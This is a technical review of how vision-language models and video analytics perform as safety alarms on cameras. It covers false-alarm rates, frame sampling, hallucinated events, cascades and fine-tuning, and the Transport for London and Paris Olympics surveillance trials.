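The wording of a general question about danger can instead push models towards false alarms. Choi, Lee and Song (2025), in *Better Safe Than Sorry?*, generated 100 pairs of images, each with an emergency and a harmless lookalike, such as a person receiving CPR and a class practising on a mannequin. They asked 14 open models whether each situation looked dangerous or safe. The models recognised 70–100% of the emergencies but also called 31–96% of the safe scenes dangerous. All 14 called the same ten safe scenes dangerous.

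Choi and colleagues attribute 88–93% of the false alarms to exaggeration, where the model described the scene correctly but overstated the risk. For example, one model warned that a child's shirt could cause choking. Far fewer errors came from mistaking an object for something else, such as a mannequin for a person. This agrees with Zhou's result, but it is weaker evidence because it relies on the models' written explanations, which may not reflect the real causes of their answers. Zhou instead changed the scene itself and measured the effect.

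### Events that fall between frames

A model can't report an event that never reaches it. If software samples $f$ frames a second and an event lasts $d$ seconds, starting at a random moment, the chance that at least one frame falls within it is

$$P(\text{caught}) = \min(1,\; d f)$$

*Caved or Convinced* (2026) points out that evenly spaced frames can miss an event only if it is shorter than the gap between them. A half-second event has a 50% chance of appearing in a frame at one frame a second, and is certain to appear at two. Seeing which way something moved takes at least two frames, and the software would need four frames a second to guarantee two during a half-second event.

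The problem is worse when a model gets a fixed number of frames for a long recording. *The Escalator Problem* (2025) gives the example of 64 frames for a five-minute video, or about one every five seconds. The half-second event then has about an 11% chance of appearing in a frame.

For *Moment-Video*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) wrote 1,000 questions about brief events, such as an object falling or an animal suddenly moving, and tested 34 models on them. In a sample of 300 questions, the median event lasted 0.54 seconds. People who checked the sampled frames could see 42–44% of the events needed to answer the questions at one frame a second, and 90–97% at eight. The figure at one frame a second is below 50% partly because a frame can fall within an event without showing it clearly.

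Sampling more frames per second helped some models a lot. Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 26.9% of the questions correctly at one frame a second and 38.3% at five, but did not improve further at eight or sixteen. Qwen3.5-27B's accuracy rose only from 24.1% to 25.7% at the highest rate. On the questions closest to an alarm's task, which ask whether something happened or what changed, Gemini 3 Flash did no better at eight frames a second than at one.

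Missing frames are only part of the explanation. The reviewers judged that eight frames a second gave four open models enough visual evidence for at least 278 of the 300 questions. The models still answered only 21–32% of those correctly, while people watching the videos scored 84% on a sample of the benchmark. These scores don't measure recall. Nearly half of the questions ask for a count, which is harder than noticing that something happened, and a system can raise a useful alarm without counting how often a person stumbled.

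Other experiments show that finding the right moment is a separate difficulty. In *The Low Frequency Trap* (2026), models had to count events in simple rendered videos. When the researchers supplied only frames from around each bounce of a ball, the share of exact counts rose from 19.5% to as much as 68.6%. A live system couldn't do this, because it would have to know in advance when the bounces occur. Removing the frames in between also removed history that the models needed for another task, tracking a changing state.

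More frames can even lower a model's accuracy. *LazySloth* (2026) tested clips a few seconds long, which fit easily within a model's input limit. On one dataset, Qwen2.5-VL-7B's accuracy fell from 47.0% at one frame a second to 11.5% with every frame included, while a small Gemma 4 model's accuracy stayed about the same. Too few frames can also reduce performance. In *The Visual Bottleneck* (2026), Qwen3-VL-8B had to mark when an event started and ended. The average overlap with the correct time span fell from 56.0% to 22.3% when the researchers cut the model's input to 16 frames. An operator therefore needs to test several frame rates on the model it plans to use.

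Accuracy also falls on longer videos. In *Moment-Video*, Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 41% of the questions correctly on videos of five to ten seconds, 29% on those of 20 to 60 seconds, and one of 21 on those over three minutes. This comparison is less controlled, because the longer videos show different events. Some models also received fewer frames per second on long videos because the total number of frames was capped. A system that checks a platform camera's video in separate three-second windows would mostly avoid the problem, but one that also gives the model the past ten minutes as context might not.

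### Small, dark and hidden objects

Resolution limits what a model can see, much as frame rate does. Gemini uses 258 tokens per frame by default, or one for every 0.39% of the picture. A distant person who takes up 5% of the frame's height and 2% of its width covers 0.1% of the picture, about a quarter of one token's share. At the low-resolution setting of 66 tokens, the same person covers a fifteenth of a token's share. The vision encoder spreads some information about an object across other tokens, so this isn't a strict limit, but it shows how little room there is for detail.

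The experiments on decision errors avoided objects this small. In Dehghan Tarzjani and colleagues' image pairs, the changed region covered a median of 2.65% of the picture, 26 times as much as the distant person. Zhou rejected 315 of the first 500 pairs because the worker was too small to identify, and fixed most of them by pasting in a larger image of the worker. That was reasonable for studying decisions, but neither experiment shows how often poor vision causes errors on a real camera, and their finding that models usually see the hazard applies to hazards that are easy to see.

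These experiments provide even less evidence about low light and occlusion. *Moment-Video* excluded clips with severe blur or heavy occlusion, and Zhou excluded workers who were partly cut off. *HorusEye* (2026) notes that developers typically train vision-language models on clean, well-lit images, which is a good reason to expect worse results at night or in smoke. It proposes using degraded images to test whether poor visibility also makes models report things that aren't there. An operator could run a similar test by darkening its recorded clips, or covering part of the person in them, and comparing the model's answers with those for the originals.

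### Wording and visual markers

In the tests on sports videos, a more direct question about danger produced more false alarms. Zhou tested the effect of individual words by blanking out parts of the prompt inside Qwen while leaving the picture and the length of the prompt unchanged. Blanking out the words "visible worker" raised the share of far scenes that Qwen called hazardous from 88% to 99%. (The starting figure is higher than 74% because this run used lower-resolution images and a slightly longer prompt.) When all the words describing the task were blanked out, Qwen answered HAZARD for every picture.

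The detailed wording therefore reduced false alarms, but only slightly. A vague prompt such as "report any hazard" might do worse, but Zhou didn't test shorter prompts written by a person, which a model may handle differently from a prompt with parts removed.

Marks drawn on an image can also affect a model's judgement of danger. In *SAVeS*, Hinojosa, Grange and Ghanem (2026) gave models an image and an instruction, then added coloured circles, the coordinates of an object, or a request to consider safety first. The models' judgements changed substantially even though the hazard in the scene stayed the same. They changed most when a circle was combined with a prompt to reason about the marked area. These cues sometimes directed a model to a real danger and sometimes made it refuse a harmless request. Some camera software draws a box around each person it detects, which may influence a vision-language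 model that then checks the image, so the operator should test the model with and without the box.

### Events that never happened

A model hallucinates when it reports something that isn't in its input. *NOAH* (2025), a test of video descriptions, counts a described event as hallucinated if it adds factual content that the events in the video can't reasonably support. *VERHallu* (2026) extends the idea to relations between events. For example, a model might correctly see a man running and a woman on the ground but wrongly report that he pushed her.

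Tests of whether models report events that never happened need to account for models that answer yes to every question. *Mitigating Video Hallucinations via Attention-Guided Representation Perturbation* (2026) describes two benchmarks that do this. VideoHallucer pairs each ordinary question with one about something false and gives credit only if the model answers both correctly, so a model that always answers yes scores zero. EventHallusion includes 95 videos with questions that suggest an absent event and 109 videos that show rare events throughout. The rare events matter because a model that relies on what usually happens in a scene may miss an unusual event as easily as it reports a common one that did not occur.

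An alarm prompt such as "Is a person on the track?" is almost always misleading, because the event it names is absent from nearly every window. Such prompts can produce many false alarms. In Zhou's control pictures, InternVL flagged every scene without a worker and answered HAZARD for 52% of ordinary photographs that showed a worker but no excavator. Qwen did so for only 2% of those photographs, so not all small models have this fault.

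Models also answer when the evidence is missing. When Liu, Zhu and colleagues removed the frames that showed the critical events, Qwen3.6-27B still got 16% of the questions right, about half its normal score. Some of those answers may have been sensible inferences from the remaining frames, and others lucky guesses. *Caved or Convinced* keeps a user's claim about a video and the number of frames the same, but shifts the frames so that they either catch or miss the events. It reports that which frames the model sees affects whether it defers to the claim. In an alarm system, a low frame rate could therefore cause false alarms as well as missed events, if the prompt suggests an event and the frames can't rule it out.

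### Repeating the tests on larger models

The strongest evidence from large commercial models concerns brief events. GPT-5.4's score on *Moment-Video* rose from 20.4% to 29.8% when the sampling rate increased from one to eight frames a second. Reviewers checked 300 questions and judged that the model's frames at the higher rate contained enough evidence to answer 253 of them, but it answered only 36% of those correctly. Sparse sampling therefore lowers accuracy, but errors remain without it, as Zhou's study found with much smaller models. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro already have stronger successors, which may do better.

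Some commercial models also exaggerate danger. The final version of *Better Safe Than Sorry?* (2026) tests 17 models, including commercial ones, and reports the same range of 31–96% of safe scenes called dangerous. All 17 misjudged the same seven scenes. The paper concludes that larger models aren't reliably better, but Qwen2.5-VL did improve with size. The precision and recall figures in the 2025 version imply that its false-positive rate per image fell steadily from 96% with 3 billion parameters to 48% with 72 billion, while recall fell only from 100% to 90%. Even the 48% rate would produce far too many false alarms for a camera.

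Dehghan Tarzjani and colleagues repeated their test on two newer open models. Gemma-4-26B had detected the hazard in 25 of the 32 unsafe images it labeled safe, and Muse-Glimmer-30B in 22 of 24. Both models are mid-sized. Tracing a hazard through a model requires access to its internals, which commercial providers don't normally offer.

Zhou tested no model larger than 8 billion parameters. The probes and internal corrections would be hard to repeat on a commercial model, but the main behavioural test would not be. It requires only 1,065 pictures, showing each scene with the worker near, far and removed, and one short question about each picture.

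## Tests of ways to reduce false alarms

Zhou's correction changed a model's internal state, which operators of commercial models usually can't do. Other methods filter the model's input, check its alerts, retrain it on labelled video or let it decline to answer. Researchers have mostly tested these methods on recorded clips, where dangerous events are far more common than on a working camera. They seldom report false alarms per camera per day, so an operator usually has to estimate that figure from the share of harmless clips or frames that were flagged.

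### Cascades

A cascade runs a fast model on every frame and sends only the suspicious frames to a slower vision-language model. In *Cerberus*, software first discards frames without movement and draws red circles or boxes around whatever moved in the others. A small image-and-text model then compares each remaining frame $v$ with a list of sentences. Some of these describe normal behaviour at the site, and 339 others name general actions. The model takes the five sentences $t$ that match best and calculates

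$$S(v) = \sum_{t \in \text{top 5}} w_t \,\text{sim}(v, t)$$

where $w_t$ is +1 for a sentence about normal behaviour and −1 for a general action. If the score falls below a threshold, Qwen2.5-VL-7B describes the frame in words, and a text model scores that description against the same list.

The paper reports that its cascade processed 57.68 frames a second with "97.2% accuracy", but the 97.2% is the cascade's AUC as a share of the AUC of a slower system, which processed 0.38 frames a second. On ShanghaiTech, the cascade had an AUC of 82.7 out of 100, with 89% precision and 48% recall. Because 42% of the test frames were anomalous, its false-positive rate works out at about 4.2% of normal frames. On a second campus dataset, recall was 41% and the false-positive rate works out at about 3.8%. At these rates, a camera's alarm would be on for roughly an hour of normal footage a day. The number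 of separate alerts would depend on how the software grouped the flagged frames.

The speed was measured on a version of the test in which only 1% of frames were anomalous. The researchers created it by duplicating normal frames, which is reasonable for measuring speed but adds no new harmless scenes that might cause false alarms. If the error rates from the original ShanghaiTech test held in this version, only about one flagged frame in ten would be anomalous, instead of nine in ten.

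The filter also did not improve accuracy, though it reduced computing time. On a sample of ShanghaiTech, the vision-language stage alone had an AUC of 84.2, compared with 82.7 for the full cascade.

The early-exit cascade that Rehman and colleagues describe has a different weakness, which is that its vision-language model never checks the alerts that earlier stages raise. A fast object detector can report an anomaly if it is confident enough. Otherwise, a second network trained on normal video tries to reconstruct the frame, and reports an anomaly if the result differs too much from the original. The vision-language model receives only the frames that neither stage has settled. Rehman and colleagues note that changes in lighting can cause false positives in the second stage.

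The design cut the average processing time from 8.7 to 2.6 seconds a frame, which is still too slow for one machine to process one frame a second. In a run over 329,000 frames, the system reported 6,990 events, or one for every 47 frames. At that rate, a camera sampled once a second would produce about 1,800 reports a day. Rehman and colleagues did not count how many of the 6,990 events were real, though some probably were, since the footage came from UCF-Crime. They give F1 scores of 0.71 to 0.72 for several threshold settings but label that table "illustrative", so the scores are weak evidence of alert quality.

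### Checking a detector's alerts

A cascade can reduce false alarms if the vision-language model has to confirm every alert. A railway could keep its single-purpose detector and send each flagged window to the model with the question "Is a person on the track?" This would be fairly cheap. For a detector with 29 false alarms per camera per day, the checks would cost about 12 dollars per camera per day at the estimated price of 42 cents per decision for Claude Opus 4.7.

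Simpler checks can greatly reduce false alarms. *A Multi-Task Deep Learning Framework for Real-Time Intelligent Video Surveillance* tested its fire and smoke detector on 49 video clips, with and without checks on size, colour and persistence. Without the checks, the detector caught all 24 fires but raised an alarm on 13 of the 25 harmless clips. With them, it caught 23 fires and raised one false alarm. With so few harmless clips, the true false-alarm rate could still be about 20% per clip, and the test doesn't establish a rate per day.

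Checking for persistence seems to have produced most of the benefit. On still images, where the software could check only confidence, size and colour, the false-positive rate fell from 19.4% to 8.9%, but recall fell from 89.7% to 53.6%. This suggests that a verifier should receive a short video instead of a single frame.

The scenes that reach a verifier are harder to judge than ordinary footage, and results from Cavasin and colleagues suggest how much this can raise its error rate. They asked four small vision-language models about 13 kinds of crime in 50 normal videos and compared the results with those for crime videos, in which many frames show nothing criminal.

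| Model | Harmless frames flagged in crime videos | Frames flagged in normal videos | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL | 6.4% | 0.07% | 92 |
| LLaVA | 17.8% | 1.4% | 12 |
| DeepSeek-VL | 55.0% | 17.1% | 3 |
| InstructBLIP | 82.0% | 41.9% | 2 |

The comparison isn't exact, because the question about each crime video always matched the crime, while the questions about normal videos included unlikely ones, such as whether an ordinary scene showed an explosion. Frames just before or after a crime can also be ambiguous. Even so, an operator who tested Qwen only on normal videos would badly underestimate its errors on suspicious-looking ones.

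At one frame a second, Qwen working alone would raise about 60 false flags per camera per day for each question, based on its 0.07% rate on the normal videos. The false flags in those videos were concentrated in 1.5% of the combinations of video and question. If software merged all the flags within a video into one alert, and videos averaged 242 seconds, as in UCF-Crime, there would be five or six false alerts per camera per day for each question.

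That rate is low compared with most in these tests, but Qwen recognised only a quarter of the relevant frames in the crime videos. It flagged at least one frame in 87% of the fighting videos but in only 23% of the shooting videos, and some of those flags may have been on the wrong frames.

### Mistakes that both stages make

The two-stage formula can be extended to stages whose errors are correlated. Let $f_1$ and $f_2$ be the false-positive rates of the detector and the verifier over all harmless windows, and $\rho$ the correlation between their errors. The share of the detector's false alarms that the verifier passes is then

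$$f_{2 \mid 1} = f_2 + \rho \sqrt{\frac{1-f_1}{f_1}\, f_2 (1-f_2)}$$

When the detector's errors are rare, the fraction under the square root is large, so even a weak correlation between its errors and the verifier's matters. Suppose the detector wrongly flags one harmless window in 1,000 and the verifier wrongly flags 5%.

| Correlation between errors | False alarms the verifier passes | False alarms a day, 100 cameras |
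|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 144 |
| 0.02 | 19% | 541 |
| 0.05 | 39% | 1,136 |

A correlation of 0.05 would give the railway eight times as many false alarms as it expected, even though a correlation that small would look negligible in most comparisons of two models.

Some evidence suggests that different vision-language models share errors on home video. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (*ALARM*, 2025) ran five commercial models from three developers on the 1,203 clips of *SmartHome-Bench*. Single models that reasoned in several steps averaged 77% accuracy and 81% recall, which implies that they flagged about 29% of the normal clips. If five such models had made independent errors, a majority vote would have flagged about 15%. The actual vote, which used a similar reasoning process, flagged about 24%.

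The 15% is approximate because it is based on the assumption that all the models are equally error-prone. The benchmark counts its ambiguous clips as abnormal, so flagging one is never a false positive, and disputed labels therefore don't explain the gap. Adding a third model to the first two raised accuracy by 6 to 8 percentage points, but accuracy then levelled off. All five models date from 2024, and newer ones may share more or fewer errors.

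Repeated checks by one model have the same limitation. The surveillance system with the fire detector also reads number plates, and combining its readings from many frames by vote raised the number of plates read correctly from 22 to 27 out of 33. It misread the other six in almost every frame, for example by taking a 5 for an S, so more votes would not have helped.

Both scoring stages in *Cerberus* use the same list of sentences, so an error in the list can affect both. When the researchers built the list from descriptions that left out what people were doing, precision fell from 89% to 54%. A second camera or a laser scanner across the track would give the verifier separate evidence.

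### Fine-tuning

Retraining can change how readily a model raises an alarm. In *Benchmarking Compact VLMs for Clip-Level Surveillance Anomaly Detection Under Weak Supervision*, Borodin, Kondrashov and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned three models with 2 to 4 billion parameters on 1,610 UCF-Crime videos. Each video had one label, normal or abnormal, which didn't show when anything happened. The researchers used LoRA, a method that trains small sets of added weights and leaves the original model unchanged. Training took about 40 hours per model.

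The published rates imply the following counts for 140 abnormal and 112 normal test videos. Both the basic prompt and the longer one call for a yes-or-no decision, but only the longer one lists steps for making it.

| Model and prompt | Abnormal videos detected, before → after | Normal videos flagged, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B, basic | 135 → 133 | 55 → about 20 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B, longer | 105 → 119 | 14 → about 4 |
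| InternVL3-2B, longer | 15 → 120 | 0 → 2 |

After fine-tuning, Gemma raised far fewer false alarms with almost no loss of recall, and InternVL, which had missed nearly every event, detected far more of them. Fine-tuning therefore seems able to reduce both false alarms and missed events, at least on videos from the same collection as the training data. It also made the models less sensitive to the wording of the prompt. Across four prompts, Gemma's F1 ranged from 0.68 to 0.82 before training and from 0.91 to 0.92 afterwards.

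The tuned InternVL has the best combination of recall and false alarms in the comparison. It raised false alarms on two of the 112 normal videos, or 1.8%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.2% to 6.3%. If those videos had the dataset's average length, this rate would mean about six false alarms per camera per day, though anything from one to 22 would fit the data. For the rail operator's 100 cameras, the central estimate is about 640 a day.

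The number of test videos is also inconsistent. Borodin and colleagues describe a test set with 150 normal videos, but the scores of their own fine-tuned models are consistent with only 112, while those of the three older systems in the comparison are consistent with 150. The fine-tuned models therefore seem not to have been tested on 38 of the normal videos, and false alarms on even a few of those would noticeably raise a false-alarm count of two.

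Delay is another drawback. The models judged whole videos, and received 32 evenly spaced frames from any longer than a minute, which is one frame every seven or eight seconds for an average video. A live system that worked this way might take up to four minutes to raise an alert and could miss a brief event entirely. Judging three-second windows instead would remove most of the delay, but the measured error rates would no longer apply.

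An operator also couldn't use these results to adjust the balance between missed events and false alarms. The reported AUC values equal the average of recall and specificity, which is what fixed yes-or-no answers produce, so they give no information about other thresholds.

The training and test videos come from the same dataset. Liu and colleagues showed with swapped locations that a model can learn to recognise the kind of recording in such a dataset instead of the crime. A railway would need to test a tuned model at stations that contributed no training video. It would also have to stage most of the falls used for training, since one real fall a year is far too few.

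### Learning what is normal at one site

Ordinary footage is plentiful, so a system can learn what usually happens at one site and report anything that departs from it. This partly answers the objection from Mumcu and colleagues that general models do not account for what is normal in a particular place.

In *Cerberus*, Qwen2.5-VL-7B describes stretches of normal video in words, and a language model turns the descriptions into general rules about the scene. The paper compares this approach with one that matches events against a list of possible anomalies written by a language model.

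| Dataset | Method | Recall | Normal frames flagged (estimated) | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ShanghaiTech | List of anomalies | 27% | 1.9% | 77.9 |
| ShanghaiTech | Rules for normal behaviour | 48% | 4.2% | 82.7 |
| NWPU Campus | List of anomalies | 22% | 2.0% | 69.2 |
| NWPU Campus | Rules for normal behaviour | 41% | 3.8% | 73.8 |

The rules nearly doubled recall but also roughly doubled the false-positive rate. An alert from either method multiplies the odds of a real anomaly by about 11 to 14, so the rules did not make alerts more trustworthy at the settings tested. The higher AUC suggests that the rules might catch more events at an equal false-positive rate. Comparing the methods at an equal rate would be more useful to an operator.

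Staff can also add rules that can't be inferred from the video. In one dataset, people walking towards or away from the camera count as anomalous, and adding a sentence that says so raised AUC by 2.3 points. When the first stage flags frames and the second clears them, the system can also turn those frames into new rules for normal behaviour, while users add rules for anomalies. Together, these two kinds of feedback raised AUC by 0.9 to 1.4 points. However, another vision-language model acted as the user, so the test doesn't show how well station staff would write such rules.

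Another approach learns what is normal from images and text together. In *Sparsity-Controllable Normality Learning With Vision–Language Models*, Chen, Dang and colleagues present a system trained on unlabelled normal video. The system stores typical patterns in a memory and tries to reconstruct new footage from them. A large reconstruction error suggests an anomaly, and the system combines these errors with a language model's score for a written description. Users can adjust how much of the memory the system draws on. Systems of this type may miss anomalies if they can blend too many stored patterns, because they may then reconstruct abnormal scenes well too.

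Chen and colleagues report state-of-the-art detection on benchmarks. Their approach does not require collecting examples of rare events, and they note that collecting them may also raise privacy concerns. But a system that flags unusual events can raise false alarms and miss dangers that are common. If the sample footage comes only from daytime, a night maintenance crew may set off the alarm. If passengers cross the yellow line every day, the system may learn to treat that as normal. For a fall onto the track, the operator would still want an explicit rule that ordinary footage cannot override.

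What counts as normal at a site can also change. *Cerberus* reports that its system struggles when this happens, for example when a restricted area opens to the public. A railway would have to update the rules before such a change or accept a burst of false alarms after it.

### Uncertainty and abstention

Answering "uncertain" removed many more of LLaVA's correct alerts than its false ones. Under the prompt to which LLaVA mostly gave that answer, Cavasin and colleagues measured a recall of 17% and a false-positive rate of 14%, compared with averages of 53% and 20% for the other two prompts. The remaining alerts were nearly worthless, since LLaVA flagged relevant frames hardly more often than harmless ones.

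Abstention can also depend on a narrow range of scores. In Rehman and colleagues' cascade, a classifier matches the model's description to a known type of event and treats poor matches as harmless. The accepted matches clustered between 0.59 and 0.61, just above the threshold of 0.54, so raising the threshold beyond 0.62 would reject most of them.

Zhang and colleagues use disagreement between models as a more careful measure of uncertainty. In ALARM, five models describe a clip, reason about whether it is abnormal, and then reconsider after reading a set of rules written by experts. The system calculates

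$$S = \alpha_1 S_{\text{data}} + \alpha_2 S_{\text{task}} + \alpha_3 S_{\text{ref}}$$

where $S_{\text{data}}$ measures how much the descriptions differ, $S_{\text{task}}$ how much the reasoning differs, and $S_{\text{ref}}$ how likely the models are to change their answers on reflection. The weights $\alpha$ are those that gave the best accuracy on training clips. The 5% of clips with the highest scores go to a person, and the five models vote on the rest.

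The table covers only the clips that the models decided. The shares of normal clips flagged are estimates from the published accuracy and recall.

| How the system chose the 5% to defer | Recall | Normal clips flagged |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 86% | 24% |
| ALARM's score | 90% | 23% |
| ICL-EU, an estimate of the models' lack of knowledge | 87% | 21% |
| LAC | 90% | 24% |
| APS | 86% | 24% |

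ALARM had the best overall accuracy, at 84.3%, compared with 81.6% for random deferral. Nearly all of the gain came from fewer missed events. False alarms barely changed, and the ICL-EU score produced slightly fewer of them than ALARM did. ALARM's weights favoured accuracy in a test where 54% of clips were abnormal, so a version tuned to suppress false alarms might perform differently.

One of the paper's theorems helps explain the limits of this approach. Compared with deferring clips at random, an uncertainty score changes the expected error by

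$$\text{Cov}\bigl(P(\text{error}),\ \mathbf{1}[\text{clip not deferred}]\bigr)$$

The covariance is negative, which reduces the error, when the system keeps the clips it is likely to get right. If all five models confidently make the same mistake, the uncertainty score will be low and the system will keep the clip. Measuring uncertainty by disagreement is therefore least useful for shared errors, which voting can't fix either.

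The amount of review work that deferral creates depends on the number of clips. A home camera that records 20 normal clips a day would produce four or five false alarms and send about one clip to a person, which some households might tolerate. On a platform camera with 28,800 windows a day, deferring 5% would send staff 1,440 windows to review in addition to any alerts.

LAC and APS come from conformal prediction, which uses a model's scores on labelled examples to set a threshold with a guaranteed average error rate. Zhang and colleagues used them only to rank clips by uncertainty, so their experiment did not test the guarantee. A guarantee over all windows would be useless on a railway, because falls are so rare that a system that never reported one would meet it.

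The operator would need separate guarantees for falls and for harmless windows. Under the standard method, guaranteeing that the system misses no more than 1% of falls on average requires at least 99 recorded falls. Limiting false positives to about one a day across the site requires around 2.9 million harmless windows, the number that 100 cameras produce in a day. Both guarantees assume that future footage is statistically like the examples, so neither would hold after the first snowfall if the examples contained no snow.

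## Trials in railway stations and at the Paris Olympics

Two public trials have tested sending live video alerts from working cameras to staff on duty. Transport for London (TfL) ran one at Willesden Green, an Underground station in north-west London, from October 2022 to September 2023. The French state organised the other around the 2024 Paris Olympics and other large events. Both used earlier video analytics, not general vision-language models. Single-purpose detectors find people and objects, and fixed rules trigger an alert, for instance when someone has stood beyond a line for 30 seconds.

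### A year at Willesden Green

TfL wanted a station with many passengers and few staff, and it kept the existing analogue cameras, which were about 20 years old. According to TfL's *Smart Stations*, the end-of-trial report, the team started with 77 possible uses and chose 11, including people on the track, people on the floor, unattended items and fare evasion. Alerts appeared on a supervisor's computer or iPad with images of the incident, and the supervisor could give each one a label:

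- "Valid (action required)" meant that the detection was correct and the supervisor needed to act on it.
- "Valid (no action required)" meant that the detection was correct but there was nothing to do, for example because the person in a restricted area was a member of staff.
- "Invalid" meant that the detection was wrong.

The system generated over 44,000 alerts in the year. About 25,000 of these, mostly for fare evasion, went only into statistics, because TfL and the unions feared that live alerts about fare dodgers could lead to violence against staff. Supervisors received the other 19,000 or so in real time, an average of 55 a day. They acknowledged over 60% of them and labelled only 1% invalid.

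If that 1% refers to acknowledged alerts, it amounts to roughly 115 errors in a year from 24 cameras, or one every three days. This probably makes the system look more accurate than it is, because staff did not respond to nearly 40% of the live alerts, and the totals include staged tests, in which the event really was happening.

The labels also seem unreliable. The system raised 644 alerts for unfolded bikes and e-scooters. TfL eventually switched these alerts off because many were false and the software could not distinguish an e-scooter from a child's scooter. Staff acknowledged 63% of alerts in the wider category of crime and anti-social behaviour. If they acknowledged bike and scooter alerts at the same rate and labelled half of those invalid, those alone would account for about 200 errors. On the other hand, the project team labelled alerts invalid when a parent and child went through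 a ticket gate together, although the software had correctly detected two people passing at once.

| Type of alert | Number, including staged tests |
|---|---|
| Unauthorised access | just over 7,000 |
| Past the yellow line for over 30 seconds | 2,194 |
| On a bench for over 10 minutes | 1,953 |
| Unfolded bikes and e-scooters | 644 |
| Loitering in a safeguarding area | 433 |
| Unattended items | 76 |
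| Arms raised | 66 |
| Leaning over the platform edge | 39 |
| Weapons | 6 |

TfL based some of the time limits for alerts about ordinary behaviour, such as ten minutes on a bench, on how people had behaved before suicide attempts on its network. Most people who sit on a bench that long are waiting for a train or a friend. Staff acknowledged only 36% of the alerts in this safeguarding group, which also includes alerts about the yellow line and the platform edge, but over 300 of them led a supervisor to announce that passengers should stand back.

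### Falls, track intrusions and weapons

TfL reports that the system detected several passengers who had fallen and needed help. The same trigger also detected people sitting with their legs over the platform edge and rough sleepers at the station entrances. When people went onto the track or into other closed areas, the system alerted supervisors, who sent staff to deal with them. These detections are useful, but TfL does not report how many falls the system missed, so its account gives little evidence of recall.

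For the weapons test, a police firearms officer carried a handgun and a machete around the station outside operating hours. TfL was pleased with the results, given the poor image quality. It had no reports of real weapons at the station during the trial, so the six weapons alerts probably all came from staged tests. If so, the detector raised no false alarms, which is impressive for a busy station, but a detector that rarely raised any alerts could do the same. Without the number of staged attempts, we can't tell how often this one missed a weapon.

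TfL had also hoped to detect aggression, but it did not have enough training data, so the system detected raised arms instead. Staff could raise their arms to call for help if they could not reach their radios.

Before launching each trigger, the team acted out the behaviour at the station, sometimes over many days. These performances helped train and test the software, so its success in detecting them is weak evidence that it would recognise a stranger's fall.

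TfL checked for missed incidents most thoroughly in fare evasion. The team watched hours of recordings, noted the incidents the software had missed and used them to train it further. The software then produced far more fare-evasion alerts, so the earlier version must have missed many incidents. TfL could do this because fare evasion happens every day, unlike falls onto the track, which are rare.

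### Why staff turned alerts off

The litter detector was very accurate. It found discarded newspapers and paper cups so often that it annoyed staff, and TfL disabled it. TfL also stopped monitoring one platform-end gate because the system correctly reported the driver walking through each time a train terminated.

Night-shift supervisors asked to have every trigger except "person on track" turned off outside operating hours, because they already knew who was working in the station. Keeping that trigger was a good compromise, since a person on the track matters even when the station is closed.

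Use of the dashboard was voluntary, and staff acknowledged fewer alerts in the later months. Some supervisors responded hours or days late. TfL then made the system close any alert after an hour without a response, which made the statistics look better but did not help passengers whose alerts had gone unanswered.

Equipment failures could also make the system miss events. It was offline for several days after a SIM card reached its data limit. In September 2022, just before the launch, a video encoder sent about 4 million frames in ten minutes instead of the expected 330,000, which overloaded the processor until it stopped handling frames. A supervisor may not notice such a failure, because the system also sends no alerts when the station is quiet. TfL added automatic reports on whether each camera was online and how many frames a second it delivered.

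ActonW3's *TfL Plans Use of AI to Identify Risks on Platforms* (2025) describes a later TfL trial at Custom House, a Docklands Light Railway station in London, where a visual recognition system looks for objects and people on the rails while ignoring trains.

### The French experiment

A French law of May 2023 allowed automated analysis of security camera footage at sporting, recreational and cultural events that faced a high risk of terrorism or serious harm. The authorisation ran until 31 March 2025 and excluded facial recognition. A decree listed eight kinds of event that the software could report. The Paris police, the national railway SNCF, the Paris transport operator RATP and the city of Cannes took part.

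The law also required an evaluation. Comité d'évaluation's *Expérimentation de traitements algorithmiques d'images légalement collectées* (2025) covers about 800 cameras in around 70 places, at a total cost of about 0.9 million euros. The three Paris users had software from Wintics, while Cannes used a product from Videtics. Neither product continued to learn after installation. The committee, which included independent members and representatives of the users, reached very different verdicts for different types of event.

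| Event | Committee's verdict | Alerts that were false |
|---|---|---|
| Entry into a forbidden zone | Satisfactory | SNCF 233 of 893; RATP 324 of 1,546 |
| Movement in the wrong direction | Satisfactory | Police 0 of 21 |
| Crowd density | Satisfactory | Police 42 of 401; RATP 41 of 346 |
| Sudden crowd movement | Uncertain | Police 0 of 2 |
| Abandoned objects | Uneven | SNCF 423 of 629; RATP 151 of 193 |
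| Firearms | Uneven | No totals; only Cannes tested this |
| Fire | Very poor | Police 3 of 7 |
| Person on the ground after a fall | Very poor | Police dropped it before live use |

The RATP figures come from the Olympics, the police figures from the Paralympics, and the SNCF figures from 56 days at six events. The police kept no such statistics during the Olympics, on the grounds that officers weren't yet familiar enough with the software.

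The evaluation reports that over 80% of SNCF's 989 alerts during the Olympics were correct, which can't be right. Of the 270 alerts for abandoned objects, 168 were false. SNCF also had 233 false intrusion alerts across all six events. Even if all 179 of its intrusion alerts from outside the Olympics were false, the other 54 false ones must have come during the Games. That makes at least 222 false alerts during the Olympics, or 22% of the total.

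### Fires, falls and guns

Results were worst for fires and falls, which are among the events for which people most want an alarm. Both products mistook car lights, emergency beacons, illuminated signs, and fountains at sunrise or sunset for fire. The police counted three false alerts out of seven, which is much better than the verdict suggests, but seven alerts are too few to outweigh what the committee learned from users.

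When the Paris police tested fall detection, the software confused people with any object of similar size in the street. It produced so many false alarms that the police did not use it live. In Cannes, the software once reported the pavement as a person on the ground. It also struggled to distinguish people who had fallen from people who had lain down on purpose. Gemini had the same difficulty in the home test after the change to its prompt.

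TfL's more positive account of fall detection may partly reflect different working conditions. TfL trained its software with staged falls in the station where it would operate. In France, the legal framework barred anyone from using the experiment to collect extra training data, so the software depended on examples the companies already had. The French evaluation was also more critical, and much of the gap might have disappeared if the same people had assessed both systems.

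Cannes was the only place to test firearm detection. Wintics had decided not to offer it because its software wasn't good enough. At the Cannes Film Festival in May 2024, an outstretched arm or someone scratching their nose could trigger an alert, and the software missed police officers' guns when the guns were close to the body. By the Christmas market, the city had chosen lower cameras and improved the settings, and the software recognised the weapons of soldiers on patrol. It still confused bag straps and pushchairs with guns. Only one alert in the Cannes tests led officers to go and check, and they found a blunt katana that someone had won at a funfair stall.

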